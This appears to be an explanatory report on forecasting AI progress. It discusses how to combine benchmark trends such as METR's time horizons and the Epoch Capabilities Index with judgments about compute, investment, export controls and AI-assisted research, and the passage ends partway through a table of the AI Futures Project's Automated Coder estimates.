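# Combining AI Benchmark Trends with Judgments About Politics and Economics

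## Benchmark trends, political drivers and the ways to join them

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a measured quantity by assuming that its past growth pattern will continue. In artificial intelligence (AI), the quantity is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to successive models. The forecaster plots the scores against the models' release dates, fits a line and extends it to predict next year's score.

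AI progress also depends on factors that benchmarks don't measure. Companies need scarce chips and outside investment to train models, and governments can forbid or subsidise the work. An export control, a slump in investment or a war could change the trend in benchmark scores, but past scores contain little information about how likely these events are. Forecasters have to judge how likely they are and combine that judgment with the trend. Sales planners, election forecasters and sea-level scientists have long faced the same problem.

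### The time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the time horizon of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent itself is usually several times faster than the expert.

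METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

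Time horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters describe the growth by its doubling time. With a starting horizon H₀, a doubling time T and an elapsed time t, the forecast is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made such a calculation in January 2026. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Just under two more doublings would bring the horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth seemed like it might be faster than the long-run rate, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By then METR had estimated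 a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's task suite was running out of hard tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information, gives the update's main figures: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week, taken as 40 hours, is at Cotra's 80th percentile. The comparison is loose because the new suite contains much longer tasks and METR mostly estimated their human times instead of measuring them.

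How far ahead the line reaches depends heavily on which stretch of the past the forecaster fits. METR (2026), in a January release of a larger task suite, put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record and at 130.8 days for models since 2023. Here is what those two rates and the November one imply, starting each time from 40 hours in November 2026:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | November 2027 | November 2028 |
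|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | METR, whole record | 3.6 times | 145 hours | 525 hours |
| 130.8 days | METR, models since 2023 | 6.9 times | 277 hours | 1,910 hours |
| 3.6 months | November update, as Faisal reports it | 10 times | 403 hours | 4,060 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend line reaches about 13 work weeks and the fastest reaches roughly two working years. The results differ by a factor of nearly eight even before the calculation includes any political events.

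Errors in the level of the horizon affect a forecast less than errors in its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would move the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

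A harder problem for extrapolation is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate measured while models were improving within that range need not hold for longer tasks.

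### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best models then score so high that the test no longer separates them. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units have no natural meaning, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

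In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the highest index score was 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. Extending the faster trend gives a top score of 168.8 (90% interval 165.2 to 175.0) for 3 December 2026. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, those two newer models have since taken the lead on the index.

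Hong's own test shows why a forecaster should be careful about what the line predicts. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR likewise cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear goals and success criteria that a computer can check. In the most aggressive version of the complaint, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios depend on the conversion, which critics of the post have questioned. Even if the ratios are several times too large, a forecast of METR's time horizon applies to well-specified software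 tasks, and anyone who wants a date for automated research or lost jobs needs a further step.

### What the line takes for granted

Epoch AI's interval is a good place to see what a trend forecast contains. Epoch resampled its data 500 times, fitted a straight line to each version, and allowed for the way individual models scatter around the line. The probability that the next leading model scores at most x at date t is then

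P(score ≤ x) = (1/500) × Σ F((x − a − b·t) / s),

where a and b are the starting point and slope of one fitted line, s is the typical distance of models from that line, and F is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The result is a mixture: a probability distribution made by adding several distributions, each multiplied by its weight, here 1/500. Its width reflects noisy scores and uneven models. All of it comes from past scores, on the assumption that the straight line goes on.

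Benchmark trends can break. The non-reasoning trend stood at 132.7 in mid-September 2024. At 6 points a year, it would have reached about 143 by June 2026, but the leading model actually scored 162.5. A technical invention caused this upward break, although most discussion of shocks is about slowdowns.

METR considered fitting a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, but rejected it. The horizon data show no sign of slowing, and when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early, steep part, tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. If growth is going to slow for outside reasons, the evidence has to come from something other than the horizon data.

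Anyone who extends a benchmark trend assumes that chips, money, research and permission to build will keep growing much as they have. A political or economic driver is an event or policy outside the benchmark data that can change the trend. Four such drivers matter most here.

Chip supply is the most direct political driver. Compute, the computing power used to train AI models and run experiments on them, has grown because manufacturers kept delivering more and better chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have kept advancing despite the restrictions. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had passed in March.

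AI companies commit money to chips and data centres long before the revenue arrives, so their plans depend on lenders and shareholders, who can all change their minds at once. After the dot-com peak of March 2000, the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than three quarters of its value in two and a half years. Telecommunications companies cut their spending on networks sharply, but the fibre they had already laid stayed in the ground. Installed chips would likewise keep running in an AI slump, so its effect on model scores would probably lag well behind its effect on share prices.

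A forecaster has to ask which quantity a regulation affects. A cap on training compute would slow capability growth itself. A rule requiring approval before release could flatten the trend in public models, which METR's page covers, without affecting a company's internal models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does neither, though it puts extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models.

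The last driver, conflict, acts partly by changing the others. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a blockade of the island would cut chip supply and frighten investors at the same time. It might also lead governments to spend heavily on AI for military reasons. Since one event can affect several drivers, a forecaster who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance that they all turn unfavorable at once.

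### Five ways of joining the two

Suppose the trend gives a time horizon of 400 hours a year from now, and a forecaster worries that a new export control will slow progress. There are five common ways to account for that possibility in the forecast.

1. In a judgmental adjustment, a person changes the model's forecast directly. The forecaster looks at 400 hours, thinks about the export control, and writes down 300.
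2. An equal-weight average combines forecasts that people and models made separately, and every forecast counts the same. If an expert on chip policy expects 200 hours, the average with the trend is 300.
3. Pooling with performance weights gives more influence to sources that have been more accurate on questions with known answers. If the trend's record earns it three quarters of the weight and the expert gets one quarter, the pooled forecast is 350 hours.
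4. The forecaster can instead judge how hard the event would hit one driver of the trend, such as compute, and let a model translate the damage into slower growth of the horizon. If the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to 5, the horizon after a year is about 210 hours.
5. A scenario tree is a set of exclusive branches, each with a probability and its own conditional forecast, that is, a forecast that holds only if a stated event happens or a stated assumption is true. With an 80% chance of no new control and 400 hours, and a 20% chance of a control and 210 hours, the average over the tree is 362 hours.

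The first two methods give the same 300 hours here, but they can go wrong in different ways. An adjustment starts from the model's number, so the person may stay too close to it or overreact to a vivid piece of news. A separate forecast avoids that anchor if the expert made it before seeing the trend. Passing a shock through a driver makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but it requires a sound model of how the driver affects the score.

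A scenario tree requires the most judgments, and its average can mislead. In the example, the average is 362 hours, but the forecast is 400 hours in one branch and 210 in the other. The useful output is the mixture of the branches' distributions. The tree also lets the forecaster drop a branch once events have ruled it out. If the government announces the control next month, the forecaster can move to 210 hours without starting again. Someone who had cut the forecast to 300 without a tree would have to remember how much of the cut was for that event.

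### Double counting

All five methods can count the same effect twice. A trend fitted to data from years when export controls were in force already includes part of their effect, so a forecaster who then lowers the forecast to account for the controls subtracts that part again.

For example, the top score for a Chinese model in Epoch AI's data rose from 139.7 in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) to 157.3 in July 2026 (Kimi K3), or about 12 points a year. American export controls were in place the whole time. Suppose, for illustration, that they slowed Chinese developers by 3 points a year, so the score would have risen by 15 a year without them. A forecaster who subtracts 3 from the measured 12 to account for the controls gets 9, but counts their effect twice. If the controls stay as they are, the forecaster should make no adjustment. If new rules increase the slowdown to 5 points a year, the forecaster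 should subtract only the extra 2, which leaves 10. If the United States lifts the controls, the forecaster should add something.

So forecasters need to ask how each driver will differ from its average over the fitted period. METR's longer fit starts in 2019, more than three years before the controls, so it includes less of their effect than a fit that starts in 2023. Both of METR's fits cover years of rapidly rising investment, so even steady spending would be a change from the conditions behind the trend, though it would not look like a shock.

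Expert judgment introduces a second kind of double counting. An expert who has studied METR's chart has probably already used it to forecast the next model, so averaging that forecast with the chart gives the chart more weight than the average assigns it. Ten experts who have all read the same chart also provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

### Scoring the forecasts

To find out which method works, researchers need forecasts with known outcomes and a way to score them. For yes-or-no events they usually use the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. For a forecast of probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so results from different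 studies are not always on the same scale.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of five events, such as new export rules or the passage of a bill, and four of them happen. The squared error is 0.04 for each event that happens and 0.64 for the one that doesn't, for an average of 0.16. A colleague who was certain of all five would have an error of 0 on the first four and 1 on the last, for a worse average of 0.20.

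The first forecaster was also well calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, and 80% of the events given an 80% forecast came true. This does not require much insight, because someone who knew only that such events usually happen four times in five could have made the same forecasts. A third forecaster who gave 95% to the four events that happened and 20% to the one that did not would score 0.01, because the Brier score also improves when a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

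Five questions, or a single numerical forecast, are far too little to establish anyone's calibration. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so about 60% of outcomes should fall inside such ranges over many forecasts. One result near the upper edge could come from a well-calibrated forecaster or from one who habitually guesses too low. The data are even scarcer for blockades and investment crashes, which have few past cases to score forecasters on.

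## A compute slowdown carried into METR's time-horizon trend

Little historical evidence shows how a blockade or an investment crash would affect benchmark scores. The effect on compute is easier to judge because analysts already track chip deliveries and spending plans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows how to turn a judgment about compute into a revised forecast of METR's time horizon. Under the paper's assumptions, the horizon's growth slows in proportion to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

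Halving the growth rate is much milder than halving the compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would still grow by a factor of 1.8 a year (the square root of 3.3) after the rate halved.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation starts from two exponential trends that held up to 2025. The time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research, including both training runs and experiments, grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3 times a year. To estimate the growth in compute, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then converted dollars into computing operations, partly by guessing which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

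The first equation makes the horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C).

If a better training method produces the same model with half the operations, A has doubled. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Economists use the same form for the growth of ideas in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute that a company uses for experiments, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. The positive exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck, so extra labor, human or artificial, would not speed up the search.

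Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows quickly, the numerator pulls ahead and algorithms improve faster, until the denominator catches up. The growth rate settles where the two rise at the same speed. Writing g for a growth rate, that means

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

Compute has grown so fast that half of any gap to this steady rate closes within months, and the authors ignore the transition.

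The horizon's own growth rate follows from the first equation:

g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A).

Here ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, both grow at its rate g, and

g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since g_Y and g were both constant in the historical data, ε must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, in which every tenfold increase in A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, a forecaster doesn't need to know ε, λ or β separately, because past growth already contains their combined effect:

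future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

In this model, a compute slowdown reduces progress in two ways. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does the supply of experiments that would make later runs more efficient. The second effect is nearly as large as the first if λ/β at OpenAI is about 0.95, which is an outside estimate.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

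The historical trend can't show whether F is a power law, because algorithms and compute improved together. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at families of models that share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. They chose Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each family, with the same slope in both.

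The time horizons for the Llama models come from measurements on METR's own tasks, made less carefully than METR's usual ones. The other horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks, for a total of 30 data points. After each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the biggest model had little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. To correct for this, the authors replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good fit to the training data, which raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 when algorithms stay the same.

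A straight line over four orders of magnitude is decent support for the power law, but it comes from only two model families, and some bend remains after the correction. A more flexible curve fits better (R² of 0.972) and shows diminishing returns to compute. The tasks may also distort the slope. Fithian found a flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, and a model family whose horizons cross it would show a steeper slope than it would on longer tasks.

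The bigger gap is that the test covers only the first equation. Comparing models with the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues use their framework to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2× to 37×. Estimates from other methods are not much more certain. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of them by almost a factor of ten. Epoch also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. If so, algorithmic progress depends on compute even more directly than the second equation implies.

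### What OpenAI's spending plans implied

The authors based their slowdown scenario on OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

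AI agents would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2029 at the old growth rate, but in 2033 under OpenAI's projection. The delay is longer at 80% reliability, with one-month tasks arriving seven years later than under the simple trend.

Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the way to them lies in the slow period. Suppose growth falls to a fraction r of its old rate at time t₀, and the old trend would have reached a milestone at a later time t*. The remaining doublings now take 1/r times as long, so

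delay = (t* − t₀) × (1/r − 1).

If growth falls to a third of its previous rate, a milestone that was one year away comes two years late, and one that was three years away comes six years late. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% version of a milestone has more doublings left when compute growth slows, and so it is delayed longer.

Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years under the more flexible curve, compared with two years under the power law. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main delay estimates as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

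The 2033 date is no more reliable than OpenAI's projection, which was one company's plan as of a single month. The authors call the scenario primarily illustrative, and they published a web tool that converts other paths of compute or spending into horizon forecasts. A forecaster who expects an investment slump in 2027 can enter that path instead.

### Why compute might slow without a shock

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow even if nothing dramatic happened. Their argument concerns lead time, the time between planning a project to build a new AI model and deploying the model. Small projects can rent chips within hours or days. Larger ones have to wait for buildings, power plants and eventually new chip factories:

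| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

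The estimates imply that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. The returns are too uncertain for investors to pay for several such increases at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one increase, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Each decision has to wait for the previous project, so the longer lead times add up.

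At the time of the analysis, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035. The expansion would then take ten years instead of five, halving the average growth rate of spending. The time horizon would take somewhat less than twice as long to double, because chips would continue to deliver more computation per dollar.

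Edelman and Ho point out several reasons the effect could be smaller. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay to shorten the schedule. Investors might also learn from better benchmarks what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. The argument applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing for another year or two if companies moved chips from other uses to training.

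Adding this delay to the one from OpenAI's projection could count some of the same effect twice. OpenAI's planners presumably know how long data centres take to build, so the slowdown they project after 2028 may already include much of the lead-time effect.

### One year of results

Since the note appeared, the horizon has grown much faster than in either of the note's two paths. METR estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Had the leading horizon doubled every seven months from then, it would have reached 40 hours around the start of 2028. According to the figures in Faisal, it reached 40 hours by November 2026. That is 4.1 doublings in 15 months, or roughly one every 3.6 months, measured across the old and new task suites.

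This result is little evidence for or against the slowdown itself. OpenAI projected that compute would grow at close to the old rate until about 2028, so the error so far lies mostly in the authors' baseline, the seven-month trend. They forecast a slowdown only if compute growth slowed, which hasn't happened yet.

Spending has, if anything, run ahead. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Their fast-rising revenue and funding made this possible. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. The same Epoch analysis gives a reason to expect a slowdown later. Once the leading companies use a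 much larger share of the world's AI chips, their compute can no longer grow faster than chip production by taking a bigger share.

By the formula, faster compute growth would explain the drop in the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 only if compute grew about 10-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that training compute was not growing fast enough to explain the speedup.

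The first acceleration came earlier, with the arrival of reasoning models, and it had already cast doubt on the assumption of one constant growth rate. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers used much more compute to run finished models, trained models more heavily by trial and error, and had them write out their reasoning. The compute series behind the formula covers training and experiments but not the running of finished models, so the formula doesn't account for longer horizons that developers get by letting a model think for longer.

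### When AI does part of the research

The most important assumption is that labor doesn't limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more compute. They expect their model to hold only until one begins.

In an appendix, they also tried a version in which human researchers do matter. Labor gets a weight of 0.67 in the search for better algorithms, experimental compute gets 0.33, and the number of staff grows 1.6 times a year, the rate at which OpenAI's staff had grown. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, so the doubling time rises from 7 months to a little under 13, instead of to 14. Including human researchers barely changes the forecast because companies can't hire them nearly as fast as they buy chips.

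AI labor can grow far faster than human labor. With the same constants, if compute had been growing 3.3 times a year, effective research labor would have to grow about 5.5 times a year to fully offset a halving of compute growth. No company could hire at that rate, but copies of a capable model might supply that growth, at least for a while.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labor AI has already added by working backwards from the doubled pace at Anthropic. The estimate again treats progress as the product of algorithms and training compute. If compute growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. That improvement depends on experimental compute as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra settles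 on perhaps 10 times for today, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times.

In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' productivity would be enough to double overall progress. The difference between 3.5 and 10 shows how uncertain the weights of labor and compute in AI research are. Both figures imply that compute still holds research back, because otherwise a 3.5-fold gain in labor would speed up progress by the same factor.

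Anthropic's figures from the spring show the same pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. According to METR's July note, Anthropic nevertheless estimated that the model sped up its research overall by well under a factor of two. The staff may have overestimated their own productivity, but a shortage of compute for experiments would also produce such a gap.

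The best partial defence of the compute formula comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR had tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. In the model he uses,

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

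Once Tadepalli allows for a matching increase in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He infers that increase from Anthropic's incentives, so he could be wrong about it. The increase is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because that finding was about training runs and his argument is about experiments.

His exponents also imply that if a chip shortage halved the research compute of a laboratory full of AI researchers, its software progress would still slow by 27%. The laboratory could make up the loss with about 1.8 times as much labor, but AI researchers also run on chips, so the shortage would limit how many it could use.

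### Using the formula now

The evidence from 2026 rules out using the formula with its original seven-month baseline to predict dates. Forecasters can still use the formula to estimate how much a fall in compute growth would slow the current trend, as long as they allow for the part of the trend that may not depend on compute.

If compute growth halves now, with the horizon at 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the doubling time becomes 7.2 months, provided all of the horizon's growth still depends on compute. At the other extreme, only the old seven-month trend would depend on compute, and the growth above it would come from AI labor that the slowdown doesn't affect. The old trend supplied 1.7 doublings a year and the current one supplies 3.3. Halving the old part removes about 0.9 and leaves 2.5 doublings a year, or one every 4.8 months.

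| Assumption | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6 months | 403 hours |
| Compute growth halves, AI labor unaffected | 4.8 months | 223 hours |
| Compute growth halves, all growth depends on compute | 7.2 months | 127 hours |

The last row is the better guide when one cause affects both labor and compute. Whitfill and colleagues make this point about an investment slump, which would reduce both hiring and chip purchases. A conflict over Taiwan that stopped chip deliveries would likewise restrict AI researchers and experiments. The middle row suits a rule that limits the size of training runs but lets companies use their chips for research. Neither row accounts for AI labor that keeps accelerating on its own, in which case even 223 hours could be too low.

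The formula describes growth after it has settled at a new rate, so it will exaggerate the effect of a slowdown in the first months, when companies are still releasing models trained on earlier chips. A temporary shock also needs different treatment from a lasting one. If a company loses a fifth of its compute once and then returns to growing 3.3 times a year, it needs a little over two months to recover, and every later milestone, however difficult, is delayed by about the same amount.

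For the same reason, the four-year delay to one-month tasks no longer holds. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one working month (about 167 hours) around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. If that slowdown comes in 2028 as projected, it will delay longer tasks and tasks that need higher reliability.

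## The AI Futures Project: three trends averaged, then adjusted by judgment

Whitfill and colleagues adjusted one trend using one judgment, about compute. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, extends three trends, combines them with weights that each forecaster chooses, and then lets each forecaster adjust the result using their own judgment. It has also publicly revised its forecasts several times since April 2025 and explained why, so outsiders can see where the errors came from.

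The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build AI that outperforms people. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland leads the all-time rankings of a forecasting programme run by RAND, a research institute. In the story, AI takes over nearly all of OpenBrain's coding in early 2027, China steals the company's leading model, the US government steps in, and within about a year AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later because their distributions had long tails of later dates.

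The group now forecasts several milestones, most of which it defines by what an AI company would choose to do:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
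- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These definitions stay meaningful after benchmarks saturate, but no chart shows progress towards them. A forecaster has to judge which time horizon, or which level of some other measure, would correspond to an Automated Coder.

### Three anchors for one date

The AI Futures Project's main tool is a computer simulation that it introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (the product A × C in Whitfill and colleagues' first equation). Effective compute rises as compute, human research staff and AI's own contribution to research grow, and a milestone arrives when it reaches a required level.

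The hard part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In the first version, the forecaster guessed what METR time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then worked out how much effective compute would produce it. That guess is very uncertain. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply horizons will accelerate as effective compute grows, and small differences in that assumption can change the forecast date substantially.

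In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more anchors in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simulation already contains a formula for uplift at each level of capability. Once the authors set today's uplift, its growth rate and how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, the formula determines the capability level at which AI can do the whole job.

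The second trend is revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in August the authors estimated that the index was growing by 15 points a year. Extending both trends gives tenfold revenue growth a year, which Anthropic has achieved for several years. The authors expected growth to slow, so they used five- to sevenfold instead, which cut the measured trend by 15–30% on a logarithmic scale before they ran the simulation. They also had to guess how much a company would earn when it achieved an Automated Coder.

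Each anchor gives a probability distribution over dates, and the overall forecast is a mixture:

P(t) = w_U × P_U(t) + w_H × P_H(t) + w_R × P_R(t).

P(t) is the probability that an Automated Coder arrives by date t. The subscripts stand for uplift, horizon and revenue, and the weights add up to 1. Each author chooses their own weights and justifies them by argument. They aren't performance weights, because no prediction of an Automated Coder's arrival from any of the anchors has been checked against the outcome. The authors give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of the uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of the horizon or revenue that would accompany it, and because they expect uplift to grow more smoothly. They also argue that the horizon is easier to measure than uplift and measures coding ability more directly than revenue does.

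In August the weights barely affected Kokotajlo's median because the three anchors gave nearly the same date. He saw this agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident, although all three anchors use the same simulation and depend on the same person's guesses. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his.

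### Kokotajlo's uplift numbers

The simplified model takes three numbers and needs no simulation. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model assumes exponential growth in the excess over 1. With current uplift u₀, a required uplift u* and a doubling time T, the wait is

t = T × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

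All three inputs combine measurements with judgment. A METR study of today's uplift found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR believed this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole, which is probably lower than the figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo settled on 2.

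The doubling time comes from the same kind of survey. Anthropic employees' reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. The later survey covered an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. If employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time isn't affected. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both felt that growth was slower. The required uplift of 20 was also reduced, from the 32 that the full simulation gives in the median case.

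Changing one input at a time shows how much these choices matter:

| Change from Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
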